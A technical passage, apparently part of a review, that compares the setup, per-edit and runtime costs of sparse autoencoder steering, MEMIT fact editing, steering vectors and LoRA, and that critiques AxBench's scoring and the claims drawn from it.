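These times also appear to cover one training run with the settings already chosen. To choose them for sparse-to-sparse learning, the team considered four learning rates, four dictionary sizes and three sparsity levels for each of its two phases. Trying every combination in full on Gemma-2-2B would take 144 runs and about 1,770 hours. The team may well have tried fewer combinations or used shorter runs, but a search can still take far longer than the 12.3 hours in the table. A builder with published settings for a similar model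 can avoid most of this search.

End-to-end training may not need 50 hours either. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) used the end-to-end objective only for the last 25 million tokens of dictionary training. This usually matched or beat full end-to-end training on the same data, in about half the time.

The saving can be much larger when a team trains several dictionaries. Karvonen gives the example of six dictionaries at a middle layer. End-to-end training quadruples the compute for each pass through the language model. It doubles the compute again because it has to run the whole model, where plain training could stop halfway, and multiplies it by six because the dictionaries can't share activations. Together these multiply the compute for running the language model by up to $4 \times 2 \times 6 = 48$.

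With only 20 latents active per token, the short version of end-to-end training did worse than the full version and was still improving when it ended. Even where it worked, it improved some practical measures of dictionary quality and worsened others. The results are good evidence that someone who wants accurate reconstructions can avoid most of the end-to-end training, but weaker evidence that someone who wants to edit the model can.

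### Why MEMIT needs a setup at all

ROME and MEMIT have to run a new model over a large amount of Wikipedia text before they can edit it, although fact editors have a reputation for needing no training. The original MEMIT procedure uses about 44 million tokens for each layer it edits. Gupta and colleagues report about 6 hours per layer and 36 hours in total for GPT-J on one A6000 GPU. Llama-2-7B takes about 40 hours.

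The reason lies in the formula for the edit. MEMIT changes a weight matrix $W_0$ that turns keys into values. Put the keys for the new facts side by side in a matrix $K_E$, and the values they should produce in $V_E$. Put a sample of ordinary keys, whose outputs should stay the same, in $K_0$. MEMIT looks for the new matrix $\hat{W}$ that minimizes

$$\lambda \|\hat{W}K_0 - W_0K_0\|^2 + \|\hat{W}K_E - V_E\|^2$$

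The left-hand term penalizes changes to ordinary outputs and the right-hand term penalizes getting the new facts wrong. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

Write the change as $\Delta = \hat{W} - W_0$, and the gap between wanted and current values as $R = V_E - W_0K_E$. The expression becomes

$$\lambda \|\Delta K_0\|^2 + \|\Delta K_E - R\|^2$$

At the minimum its derivative with respect to $\Delta$ is zero:

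$$\lambda \Delta K_0K_0^T + (\Delta K_E - R)K_E^T = 0$$

Collecting the terms in $\Delta$ gives the solution:

$$\Delta = R K_E^T \left(\lambda C_0 + K_EK_E^T\right)^{-1}, \qquad C_0 = K_0K_0^T = \sum_i k_i k_i^T$$

The ordinary keys appear only through $C_0$, so a team can store $C_0$ instead of the keys themselves. Researchers call $C_0$ the covariance matrix, although they don't subtract the mean. For GPT-J, each key has 16,384 numbers, so 44 million keys would take up about 2.9 terabytes, while $C_0$ takes up about one gigabyte. $C_0$ also doesn't depend on the new facts, so a team can compute it once and use it for every edit to the original model.

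Leaving $C_0$ out would remove the protection for ordinary outputs. It would also usually break the formula, because the matrix in brackets would have no inverse. Each key contributes a term $kk^T$, which covers one direction in the space of keys. Keys have $d_k$ numbers, so the matrix has an inverse only when the keys cover all $d_k$ directions. A single new fact covers one of them, so the ordinary text has to supply the other $d_k - 1$.

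That gives a minimum of about 16,384 tokens for GPT-J, provided no key is a combination of the others. The usual 44 million tokens is nearly 2,700 times as many.

### Cutting the precomputation

Gupta and colleagues tested how close to the minimum number of tokens they could get, and called the resulting method FastMEMIT. They made edits from CounterFact, a standard dataset of false statements for a model to adopt, in batches of 1 to 1,024. Their overall score combines three percentages: how often the model assigns the new fact a higher probability than the old one, how often it does so for a rephrased prompt, and how well neighbouring facts are preserved. The table gives the scores for 44 million tokens and for one, two and ten times the minimum.

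| Model and batch size | 44 million | 1× | 2× | 10× |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-J, 1 edit | 90.9 | 50.4 | 85.5 | 88.7 |
| GPT-J, 16 edits | 91.4 | 47.2 | 91.6 | 91.5 |
| GPT-J, 256 edits | 90.2 | 63.2 | 90.1 | 90.2 |
| Llama-2-7B, 1 edit | 79.0 | 53.4 | 65.0 | 83.8 |
| Llama-2-7B, 16 edits | 84.6 | 47.2 | 80.6 | 89.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, 256 edits | 77.6 | 63.0 | 71.5 | 78.7 |

The paper lists the first figure as 86.3, but the three percentages it gives for that case (100, 94.75 and 80.34) have a harmonic mean of 90.9. For single edits to GPT-J, ten times the minimum looks better than 44 million tokens with the published figure, but it is slightly worse with the corrected one.

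The method fails at exactly the minimum. For single edits to GPT-J, the model preferred the new fact only 51% of the time, which is about chance. An inverse may exist at this point, but some directions are probably estimated from almost no data. The formula can then make huge changes in those directions with almost no penalty, and the model handles ordinary text worse when that text's keys point the same way.

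Doubling the tokens is enough to make editing work on GPT-J for all but the smallest batches, but Llama-2 needs more. Its keys overlap so much that the matrix sometimes had no inverse for batches of up to about ten edits, and the team had to add a small correction term to the formula. Small batches are the hardest because the edits themselves supply few directions. The correction may also have raised Llama-2's single-edit score at ten times the minimum, so that score doesn't show that using less text is better.

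The main risk of using fewer tokens is damage to neighbouring facts. After single edits to GPT-J, the share of these facts that survived fell from 80% with 44 million tokens to 68% with twice the minimum number, and recovered only to 75% with ten times the minimum. ROME has a similar problem on Llama-2. Gupta and colleagues describe its batch version as within 95% of full performance at twice the minimum, but their table gives single edits a score of 74.4, which is 92% of the full-performance score of 80.8.

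The recommended token count, ten times the minimum, is about 0.25% of the original count for Llama-2 and about 0.37% for GPT-J. If time falls in proportion, GPT-J's setup would take about eight minutes instead of 36 hours. The reported times add up layer by layer, but one run through the unedited model produces the keys for every layer at once, so there may be another easy way to save time.

The tests used three models with up to 7 billion weights. They didn't include sequential editing, where each edit builds on the last, or measure how a smaller precomputation affects the model's other abilities. Eight minutes of preparation may therefore not be enough for hundreds of successive edits.

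Using more text doesn't always make the matrix invertible. If part of a layer never activates, for example, its entries in every key are zero no matter how much text is used. In 2023 Yao and colleagues found that ROME and MEMIT worked on GPT-NeoX-20B but failed on OPT-13B, where the matrix had no inverse. On one dataset, ROME got only 22% of the OPT-13B edits right, and MEMIT 8%.

### Editors that need training

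Other fact editors require training during setup. The hypernetwork MEND took Yao and colleagues over 7 hours to train. Training it also took more than 60 gigabytes of GPU memory. SERAC took over 36 hours on three V100 GPUs because it trains both a small model and a classifier that identifies which questions the edits affect. Both methods also need a dataset of example edits. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, since they come from 2023 and the hardware was already old.

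*Learning to Edit* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trains the language model itself to use new facts that appear in its prompt. This training took about 9 hours and 60,000 examples, some of which GPT-4 wrote. After that, each edit adds a sentence to a memory that the system searches when it receives a question. The setup cost of such a method should include the GPT-4 calls as well as the GPU time.

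### Default and necessary bills

In 2023 Yao and colleagues wrote that the precomputation for ROME and MEMIT could take "hours-to-days", and Jiang and colleagues wrote almost the same in 2024. Both were right about the standard procedure, which uses the original method's default of 44 million tokens, and their figures made these editors look slow to set up. But nobody had shown that the edits needed that many tokens. When Gupta and colleagues checked, they found that more than 99% were unnecessary for the edits they tested.

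A comparison should therefore separate the resources a team used for setup from the minimum needed for the same quality. To find that minimum, the team can repeat the setup with less text, fewer latents or fewer layers, make the same edits each time, and stop when the scores start to fall. It should then leave some margin, because MEMIT went from nearly full performance to near-random within a factor of two. The experiment itself takes resources, but other users of the same model can rely on the result. A smaller setup also means less work is lost if the model changes and the team has to start again.

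Nobody has done this as thoroughly for dictionaries. Karvonen's short end-to-end phase comes closest, but it measures reconstruction more than editing. The RadVLM dictionaries show that less than one GPU-hour of training can be enough for a narrow purpose on one kind of text. However, a dictionary trained with so little compute might not contain a usable latent for baseball, and a general-purpose dictionary probably needs far more varied text.

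The same scrutiny has to apply to both sides of a comparison. A tester who cuts MEMIT's precomputation to eight minutes but leaves the dictionary's setup at its full default biases the result towards MEMIT. Methods without a setup have defaults too. Wu and colleagues used 144 examples for each steering vector, so a tester who reduces the dictionary's setup should also check whether 40 examples would have been enough.

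## Measuring the cost of each edit and of running the edited model

To test whether fewer than 144 examples would be enough, Wu and colleagues trained ReFT-r1 on ten concepts with 6 to 144 examples each. Beyond a certain number, more examples stopped helping. But the full set costs only about $0.008 per concept, so dropping two thirds of it would save about half a cent, and other parts of the per-edit cost are much larger.

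### What one edit costs

Once an engineer has a dictionary, searching its labels for a latent takes almost no computing. If the labels are poor, the engineer can choose a latent by what it responds to, but this requires examples. Wu and colleagues scored every latent on how well its activity separated the training examples. This took the same data as a steering vector, and the chosen latents steered no better than latents chosen by label. Some dictionary methods also need training for each task. *Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a small network to choose which latent to steer at each token. Training took about 37 minutes on one A100 GPU for one task on Gemma-2-2B.

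The next step for both latents and steering vectors is to search for the best strength. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths on 10 instructions, so each concept required 140 replies of up to 128 tokens. They used half of the instructions to choose the strength and the other half to score the methods. An engineer who only wanted a working edit could generate just 75 replies, 70 to choose the strength and 5 to check it.

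In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen generated 20 replies at each of 20 steering strengths, or 400 replies for every pairing of a latent with a label. They kept up to 50 pairings for each web forum that supplied their labels, so a single forum could require 20,000 steered replies. Prompting needed only 20 replies per label because it has no strength to tune. Jørgensen and Hansen say that Wu and colleagues used one strength for all concepts, but Wu and colleagues report choosing a strength for each concept.

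Tuning can take much longer than making the vector, because a model reads a whole example in one pass but writes a reply one token at a time. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026), which presents the steering method FLAS, reports that Gemma-2-2B took about 35 milliseconds to read a prompt on an A100 and about 34 milliseconds to write each token. At those speeds, the model would read 144 examples in about 5 seconds but need about 10 minutes to write 140 replies one after another. Writing many replies at once would be much faster.

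Comparing training and reply writing by arithmetic operations instead of time can reverse their order. *Beyond Steering Vector* puts the training of one ReFT-r1 concept at about 666 trillion operations. Writing the 140 replies takes about 93 trillion on Gemma-2-2B and 330 trillion on Gemma-2-9B, at two operations per weight per token. Training needs more operations, but a GPU performs them faster because it processes many tokens together.

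The table below gives the estimated cost of one difference-in-means edit to Gemma-2-2B, based on AxBench's numbers of examples and replies. The assumed rates are $2 an hour for a GPU and $50 an hour for a person's time. Scoring each reply is assumed to take three language-model calls, each with 500 input tokens and 100 output tokens, at the prices Wu and colleagues give for GPT-4o-mini ($0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens).

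| Item | Quantity | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|
| Writing examples | 144 examples | $0.008 |
| Computing the vector | 5 seconds of GPU time | $0.003 |
| Writing trial replies | 10 minutes of GPU time | $0.34 |
| Scoring the replies | 420 calls | $0.06 |
| Reading 20 replies | 10 minutes of a person's time | $8.33 |

Paying the person accounts for about 95% of the total cost. If a language model does all the checking, as in AxBench, the edit costs about 41 cents, mostly for generating trial replies.

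Trying several layers multiplies the work of tuning. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), a study of steering models to resist prompts that get around their safety training, tried the middle layer and the layers on either side. For one model, a dictionary was available at only one layer, so no search over layers was possible. A dictionary can therefore seem to need less tuning only because it offers fewer choices. Steering methods may also require a search within a layer, and *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) lists finding the right component as a usual part of preparing them.

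Checking for side effects can require more replies than the strength search. In the jailbreak study, a mild setting on Gemma-2-2B left fluency at 100% and barely changed the general knowledge score, but the score for following detailed instructions fell from 65.7 to 56.4. An engineer who checked only fluency would have missed that drop. The instruction-following benchmark has about 500 prompts, so running it once takes more replies than either strength search above.

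### Charging for the model that writes the examples

Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to write the training examples, judge the replies, and write the instructions for their prompting baseline. *Beyond Steering Vector* points out that prompting "appears cost-free" but depends on calling a more capable model to write the instructions. Timing the edited model would not include that call.

The per-edit cost includes the price of the calls to GPT-4o-mini because the engineer pays it for each edit. The cost of training GPT-4o-mini is left out because the engineer doesn't pay it, just as someone who adopts a released dictionary doesn't pay to train it. The same rule applies to the dictionary's labels, since language models wrote most of them in AxBench.

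The dependence on a stronger model is a bigger problem than the price. Some engineers, for example, can't send their data to an outside company. Writing the 144 examples by hand, at three minutes each, would take more than seven hours and cost $360 at the same wage. These engineers could instead have the model being edited write the examples, then check whether the edit still works. Wu and colleagues already used that model to write the negative examples.

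### Prompt tokens and caching

How fast a model runs depends heavily on the software and on how many requests it processes at once. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence* (2026) ran the same 13-billion-weight model on an A100 in two ways, and measured 2.8 requests per second with the standard Hugging Face pipeline and 14.1 with vLLM, a program designed for serving many users. In *Sustained 70B-Class AWQ Inference on a Single NVIDIA L20* (2026), a server processing ten requests at once produced about 109 tokens per second in total, but only 11 to 15 for each request. A fair comparison of editing methods therefore requires the same software and the same number of simultaneous requests for every method.

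A 100-token instruction makes the model read 100 more tokens with every query. At GPT-4o-mini's input price, that comes to $15 per million queries.

A server can avoid most of the repeated processing through prefix caching, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists among the features of vLLM. The server processes the instruction once and stores the resulting keys and values, which are the numbers the model uses to attend to the instruction when processing later tokens. vLLM stores these in blocks of 16 tokens by default, so a 100-token instruction fills six blocks and leaves four tokens that the server probably has to process again.

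Caching doesn't remove the whole cost, because every new token still looks back over the instruction and the stored numbers take up memory. Qwen3-4B has 36 layers, each with 8 sets of keys and values of 128 numbers each. At two bytes per number, one token takes up

$$36 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 \times 2 \approx 147{,}000 \text{ bytes}$$

The instruction therefore needs about 15 megabytes, although all queries that begin with it can share one copy. A steering vector for the same model takes about 5 kilobytes, according to *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (2026).

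### Fixed vectors and LoRA

Adding a fixed vector slows a model so little that the effect is hard to measure. In *Beyond Steering Vector*, Gemma-2-2B took 34.1 milliseconds per token without steering and 34.5 with a difference-in-means vector. Gemma-2-9B was slightly faster with steering. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) timed a 70-billion-parameter model on four H100 GPUs, with and without three kinds of steering. The times differed by about 1%, and the unsteered model was slower than one of the steered versions, so the differences were probably noise.

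If every user needs the same edit, an engineer can build the vector into the model as a bias, a constant that a layer adds to its output. *Resting Neurons, Active Insights* (2025) did this with fixed vectors for a different purpose and found no measurable delay.

An edit can also change the length of replies. The Qwen3 study above steers a model only where it is uncertain. On Qwen3-1.7B, this reduced tokens per second by 1.9% but also made answers 3.6% shorter, so the average request took 12.36 seconds instead of 12.58. Steering towards baseball could easily add a paragraph about baseball to every answer. Testers should therefore measure the time per query as well as the time per token.

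If the engineer keeps a LoRA edit separate instead of merging it, each activation also has to pass through the small matrices $A$ and $B$. For a square weight matrix of size $d \times d$ and an addition of rank $r$, the original needs $d^2$ multiplications per token and the addition needs $2dr$. The relative increase is

$$\frac{2dr}{d^2} = \frac{2r}{d}$$

With $r = 16$ and $d = 4{,}096$, this is about 0.8%. *Beyond Interpretability* (Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists about 0.7% more operations for an image model with LoRA, presumably without merging the LoRA weights into the model's own. The slowdown may be larger than these percentages, because a GPU takes time to start each extra multiplication, however small.

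### When a dictionary has to run on every token

A dictionary can be nearly as fast as a steering vector or much slower, depending on what the engineer changes. Suppose the engineer always raises latent $i$ by a fixed amount $\delta_i$, decodes the result, and puts back whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct. The new activation is

$$x' = \Big(b + \sum_i (f_i(x) + \delta_i)\,d_i\Big) + \Big(x - b - \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i\Big) = x + \sum_i \delta_i d_i$$

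All the terms that depend on the encoder cancel, so the engineer can compute $\sum_i \delta_i d_i$ once and add it like any steering vector, without running the dictionary again. The jailbreak study derived this result and checked it on about 16,000 tokens for each of four models. The two calculations differed by less than two parts in ten million on average.

Clamping doesn't simplify in the same way, because the amount it adds, $(c - f_i(x))\,d_i$, changes with every token. The usual procedure, which Jørgensen and Hansen follow, runs the whole dictionary to adjust a single latent. But most of that computation is unnecessary if the dictionary uses ReLU or JumpReLU (the variant in Gemma Scope), because $f_i(x)$ then depends on only one row of the encoder.

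For a dictionary with 131,072 latents on Gemma-2-9B, whose activations have 3,584 numbers, the work per token is roughly as follows.

| Intervention | Multiplications or additions per token |
|---|---:|
| Add a fixed direction | 3,584 |
| Clamp one latent, computing only that latent | 7,168 |
| Encode and decode with the whole dictionary | 940 million |
| Run the language model itself | 9.2 billion |

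Some methods need the whole encoder. Wu and colleagues note that TopK dictionaries do, because they keep only the most active latents, so whether one latent stays active depends on all the others. Methods that choose a different latent for each token also need the whole encoder. One such method, in *Control Reinforcement Learning*, added 8% to 9% to the running time on an A100.

### How the overhead can be under 5%

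In the jailbreak study, adding a precomputed vector to Gemma-2-9B took 0.07 milliseconds per token, while running the whole dictionary took 2.04. Across the four models, the whole dictionary took between 13 and 29 times as long as the vector. But the rest of the model takes far longer than either. In *Beyond Steering Vector*, Gemma-2-9B took about 57 milliseconds per token without steering, so an extra 2.04 milliseconds would add 3.6%. For Gemma-2-2B, the same calculation gives 2.7%. Both percentages are rough estimates because they combine timings from different experiments.

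An overhead under 5% can therefore mean that the method only adds a vector, that it runs the whole dictionary on a slow model, or that it runs the dictionary on few tokens. Chatzoudis and colleagues report less than 0.1% extra computation for a full dictionary, but they use it on just one token per image. Running it on all 50 tokens would add nearly 3%.

A faster server can make the percentage overhead much larger. If better software cut the model's time from 57 to 11 milliseconds per token but the dictionary still took 2.04 milliseconds, the overhead would rise from 3.6% to about 18%.

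Methods that run a larger network at every token slow generation more. FLAS recalculates its steering for each token, which slowed generation by 52% on Gemma-2-2B and 39% on Gemma-2-9B, while HyperSteer calculates its steering only once per prompt. *Beyond Steering Vector* predicts that better software will roughly halve these slowdowns. FLAS uses the same strength setting for every concept, so it needs no search for one. On Gemma-2-2B, this saves the 10 minutes of trial replies, but FLAS adds about 18 milliseconds per token, so the added time cancels the saving after about 270 replies of 128 tokens.

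### A saving that seemed to last 45 tokens

In *Enabling Precise Topic Alignment in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Joshi, Cintas and Speakman (2025) compared a dictionary with fine-tuning for steering a model towards a topic such as medicine. They scored each latent by how closely the texts that activate it resemble sample texts on the topic. Their "swap" method uses these scores to change which latents are active at each token. They also tested clamping the five best latents.

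| | Fine-tuned model | Unmodified model | Swap | Clamp |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Preparing one topic | 333.6 s | none | 62 s | 62 s |
| Writing a 64-token reply | 0.399 s | 6.204 s | 6.263 s | 6.639 s |

*Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering*, a later version of the paper, gives the times in the bottom row in seconds per token. If that unit is correct, using the dictionary saves 271.6 seconds of preparation but adds about 6 seconds per token, so it takes longer overall after about 45 tokens, which is less than one reply.

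The original version shows that the times are for a whole 64-token reply, so the saving lasts for about 45 replies, or roughly 2,900 tokens.

Even this corrected figure mostly reflects a difference in software. The unmodified model took 6.204 seconds with no dictionary attached, about 15 times as long as the fine-tuned model, although fine-tuning doesn't make a model faster. Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap to the research library in which they ran the dictionary. Within that library, swapping latents added only 0.059 seconds per reply, or 0.9 milliseconds per token. If the fine-tuned model ran at the same speed as the unmodified one, this added time would cancel the dictionary's saving after about 4,600 replies. Given the uncertainties in the timings, the number could be anywhere from about 3,300 to 7,300.

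Clamping added more time, 0.435 seconds per reply, but Joshi and colleagues attribute this to data type conversions in their code and expect an efficient version to be faster than swapping.

Swapping takes 0.9 milliseconds, which is about 1% of the time per token in the slow library but would be about 15% at the fine-tuned model's speed. If the dictionary step still took 0.9 milliseconds, the saving would run out after the same number of replies in both cases. A comparison should therefore report the added time in seconds and the speed of the unmodified model in the same software.

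## Holding quality fixed when methods differ

A difference-in-means edit costs about 41 cents when a language model does the checking, but in AxBench the average edit of this kind scored only 0.239 on a scale from 0 to 2. An engineer who wants a model to mention baseball and still answer the question would often pay for an edit they couldn't use.

Comparing the prices of two edits is only meaningful if the edits work equally well. Dividing score by price doesn't correct for a difference in quality. If a steering vector scores 0.24 for $0.40 and LoRA scores 0.60 for $3, the vector gives three times as many points per dollar, but nobody can combine several poor edits into one good one.

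### Three ways to match quality

Most methods have settings that exchange money for quality, such as the number of training examples, strengths or latents to try. If a setting $s$ costs $K(s)$ and gives quality $Q(s)$, a tester can ask for the lowest cost of reaching a score $q$, or for the highest score within a budget $b$:

$$C(q) = \min\{K(s) : Q(s) \ge q\}, \qquad B(b) = \max\{Q(s) : K(s) \le b\}$$

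Calculating $B(b)$ for every budget gives the full cost-quality frontier. The invented scores below show how the answers can differ.

| Budget per edit | Steering vector | LoRA |
|---|---:|---:|
| $0.40 | 0.24 | Not possible |
| $1 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| $3 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| $10 | 0.26 | 0.62 |

If the edit has to score 0.5, the choice is LoRA, which reaches that score for $3, because the vector never reaches it. With a budget of 50 cents, the vector is the only choice. The frontier shows both answers, and also shows that spending more than $3 on LoRA barely raises the score. A setup cost $S$ spread over $N$ edits adds $S/N$ to the cost of every point on a method's curve without raising any score, so the frontier also depends on $N$.

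When one part of quality matters more than the rest, a tester can hold that part fixed and compare methods on the others. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) does this with coherence. Its method learns from prompted models how strongly to steer at each token, and its advantage over other steering methods was clearest among highly coherent replies.

### When a method never reaches the score

If a method never reaches the required score, its cost at that score is undefined. The tester should write "not reached" and give the method's best score and the cost of reaching it. Extrapolating the curve to estimate the missing cost would be a mistake, because curves like the vector's flatten out.

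A method that usually fails can still be worth trying first. Suppose an attempt costs $c$, including a check that detects failure, and succeeds with probability $p$. After a failure, the engineer uses a reliable method costing $F$. Trying the cheap method first saves money on average if

$$c + (1-p)F < F, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad p > \frac{c}{F}$$

With $c$ at $0.40 and $F$ at $3, a success rate above 13% is enough. This calculation requires the share of edits that reach the standard, which can't be worked out from an average score. An average of 0.165, for example, could mean that 11% of replies scored 1.5 and the rest zero, or that 16.5% scored 1 and the rest zero.

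### How AxBench scores an edit

AxBench tests steering at two layers each of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each layer, Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts from the labels of Gemma Scope latents. They steered the model towards each concept while it answered 10 instructions from AlpacaEval, a standard set of user requests.

GPT-4o-mini then judged each reply, giving 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept ($C$), how closely it relates to the instruction ($I$), and how fluent it is ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

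$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

If any of the three is zero, the overall score is zero. A single reply can therefore score only 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2.

Two replies from *Steering LLMs?* show the effect. When steered with a latent for alcohol and asked how to say "good evening" in French, Gemma answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning about excessive drinking. The judge gave this reply 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, for an overall score of 1.5. When steered with a latent for China and asked about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model gave a guide to Beijing. That reply got 2 for the concept but 0 for the instruction, so its overall score was 0.

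An ordinary average would give the Beijing guide 1.0. It would also give 1.33 to an unsteered model that answered perfectly and never mentioned the concept, so doing nothing would look like a fairly good edit. The harmonic mean gives that model 0, but it also means that a single mistaken 0 from the judge reduces the whole score to 0. One reply described Walt Disney as a small bird who grew up among finches and sparrows, yet the judge gave it 0 for the concept of ornithology. Jørgensen and Hansen ran a small trial with Danish students, who generally gave higher ratings than the judge on some of the scores. They found no clear sign that the judge was biased, though the sample was too small to settle this.

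The score for any one edit is also noisy, because Wu and colleagues used five of the ten instructions to choose the strength and only the other five for the final score. If individual replies' scores have a standard deviation of 0.7, an average over five has a standard error of about 0.31. Averaging over 500 concepts reduces this to about 0.03 at most, so the benchmark can separate methods much better than it can separate two edits for baseball. With the same standard deviation, a tester would need about 390 replies per method for a gap of 0.1 on one edit to equal two standard errors.

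### What AxBench found

These are the average steering scores across the four layers:

| Method | Steering score |
|---|---:|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 |
| LoRA | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 |

LoReFT resembles LoRA but trains a small change to the activations instead of the weights.

If the required average is 0.5, the dictionary and difference-in-means both fail, no matter how many edits share the dictionary's setup. Both pass at 0.15, but a team with that requirement would be accepting mostly failed replies. Even prompting gets less than half of the available points.

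The required score should also be set separately for each model. *HyperSteer* (2025) reports prompting scores of 0.73 to 0.76 on the smaller Gemma model and 1.08 to 1.09 on the larger one, so a required score of 0.9 would rule out prompting only on the smaller model.

Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that prompting can seem an unfair baseline because Gemma was trained to follow instructions. That objection is reasonable in a study of how models represent concepts, but it matters little to an engineer choosing a method, since somebody else has already paid for the training.

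A more serious limit is that AxBench only tests whether a model can bring up a concept, which is easy to ask for in a prompt. *Steer Like the LLM* reports that its method compared favourably with prompting on AxBench but did worse on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows more complex instructions. *SteeringControl* (2025) tested five steering methods on safety-related behaviours in two other models, and found that success depended on the combination of method, model and behaviour. Some combinations also severely changed behaviours that nobody meant to alter. Two methods that perform equally well on AxBench may therefore perform differently on an edit meant to stop an unwanted behaviour.

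AxBench also measures detection, meaning how well a method recognizes text that contains a concept. It uses AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept gets a higher score than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Some of the texts without the concept are difficult because they use a related word in another sense. For the concept of baseball, such a text might be about the animal called a bat.

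Latents chosen by their existing labels had an average AUROC of 0.695. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the latents instead, the average rose to 0.917, which suggests that the dictionary often contained a latent that tracked the concept, but selecting by label missed it. The better-chosen latents steered no better, though. A latent detects a concept through its encoder row and steers through its decoder direction, so accurate detection doesn't guarantee effective steering.

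### Better performance at lower cost?

Wu and colleagues conclude that supervised methods such as ReFT-r1 perform better than SAEs and cost less. The scores support the claim about performance, at least for the concepts and dictionaries they tested. Neither the main text nor the appendices include a table to support the claim about cost, and the only prices they give are for generating data.

We can make a rough estimate from figures given earlier. For a dictionary of 16,384 latents trained on 4 billion tokens from Gemma-2-2B, running the model takes about $2.1 \times 10^{19}$ operations and training the dictionary adds about $0.2 \times 10^{19}$. Training ReFT-r1 on the same number of concepts, at 666 trillion operations per concept, takes about $1.1 \times 10^{19}$. The table uses Potts's chip speed and hourly prices.

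| Item | One dictionary | ReFT-r1 for 16,384 concepts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Computing | $75–$126 | $36–$61 |
| Labels or training examples | $16 | $131 |
| Total | $91–$142 | $167–$192 |

At equal size, the dictionary may be slightly cheaper. But these totals leave out storage, failed runs and the strength search, and the price of the labels is hypothetical, so it's safer to say the two cost about the same. For the 500 concepts that AxBench tests at one layer, however, ReFT-r1 would need only about $4 of data and $1 to $2 of computing. The claim that ReFT-r1 costs less is right for a builder who wants a few hundred concepts. Nobody has shown it for a full collection, and it doesn't apply to an adopter who downloads the dictionary for free.

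### Labelling latents with people's tags

In 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen offered a partial rebuttal. They suspected that SAEs had done badly because language models had labelled the latents poorly, so they took labels from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag their own posts with words like "baseball".

They ran posts from 11 forums through Gemma-2-9B and recorded what share of each post's tokens activated each latent. If the share passed a threshold, they counted the latent as predicting the tag. They then scored each latent-tag pair by how well the predictions matched the users' tags, adjusting for how common the tag was. After dropping tags with too few posts (generally under 50) and latents with little effect on the model's output, they kept the 50 best pairs from each forum.

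On several forums, these latents steered about as well as the LoRA result from AxBench, but they still did worse than prompting. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered with 100 random latents and their original labels, the scores were close to those of Wu and colleagues, so a general difference in setup doesn't explain the improvement. They had also wondered whether AxBench's dictionaries used too many latents at once, but sparser dictionaries made little difference.

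Tuning the strength doesn't seem to be the explanation either, since both studies chose a separate strength for each concept. As an appendix describes, Wu and colleagues used a constant strength only while tuning training settings, which may be why Jørgensen and Hansen thought AxBench used one strength throughout. But Jørgensen and Hansen did search more carefully. They judged each strength on 15 replies at a time, compared with five in AxBench, so they would have picked a bad strength by accident less often.

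### Does this answer AxBench?

Wu and colleagues state in their title that simple baselines outperform SAEs, and a reader could easily conclude that latents can't steer well. Jørgensen and Hansen partly answer this by showing that some can. They selected the pairings before scoring the steered replies, so the scores couldn't influence the selection. They tuned the pipeline on seven forums and one layer, then applied it to four more forums and a second layer, none of which they had used for tuning.

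But they tested concepts for which they had already found a good latent. An engineer usually starts with the concept and would want to know how many of the tags on a forum have a latent that steers well. The 50 best pairings don't show this, because a dictionary that worked for 50 tags and failed for the rest would get the same result as one that worked for nearly all of them. AxBench's concepts also came from the dictionary, so neither study used a list of edits fixed in advance. Wu and colleagues did at least sample the labels without checking which latents were good.

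The comparison with LoRA is also weaker than it looks. Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench and didn't train LoRA on the new tags. Prompting scored higher on the tags than on the old labels, and they suggest that the model may understand these simpler labels better. If so, LoRA would probably have scored higher on the tags too. The "on par with LoRA" claim therefore compares latents on easy concepts with LoRA on harder ones.

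Steering Llama-3.1-8B with a different set of dictionaries also worked poorly, so it's uncertain how far the result extends beyond Gemma. The paper doesn't recommend the method for production in any case, and describes steering with latents as "controlled damage" to the model.

### Better labels or better latents

If poor labels are the problem, dictionaries whose latents are easier to explain should steer better. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* by training 90 dictionaries across three models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability by how well a language model could predict, from a latent's description, which texts would activate it. They measured steering by running AxBench's procedure on 100 latents from each dictionary.

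The two rankings agreed only weakly, with a Kendall coefficient of 0.298. The coefficient is the share of pairs in the same order in both rankings, minus the share in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable of two dictionaries also steered better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement was strongest among the sparsest dictionaries, with a coefficient of 0.54, and the densest ones showed no reliable agreement. A good interpretability score therefore can't replace a steering test.

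Wang and colleagues then looked for a quick way to find latents that steer. They gave the model the words "From my experience," amplified one latent, and measured how much the probability of the most likely next word changed. The latents that changed it most, in either direction, became candidates. They compared this method with the output score, an earlier filter by Arad, Mueller and Belinkov that also selects latents by their effect on the model's output.

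| Latents used | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All those sampled | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
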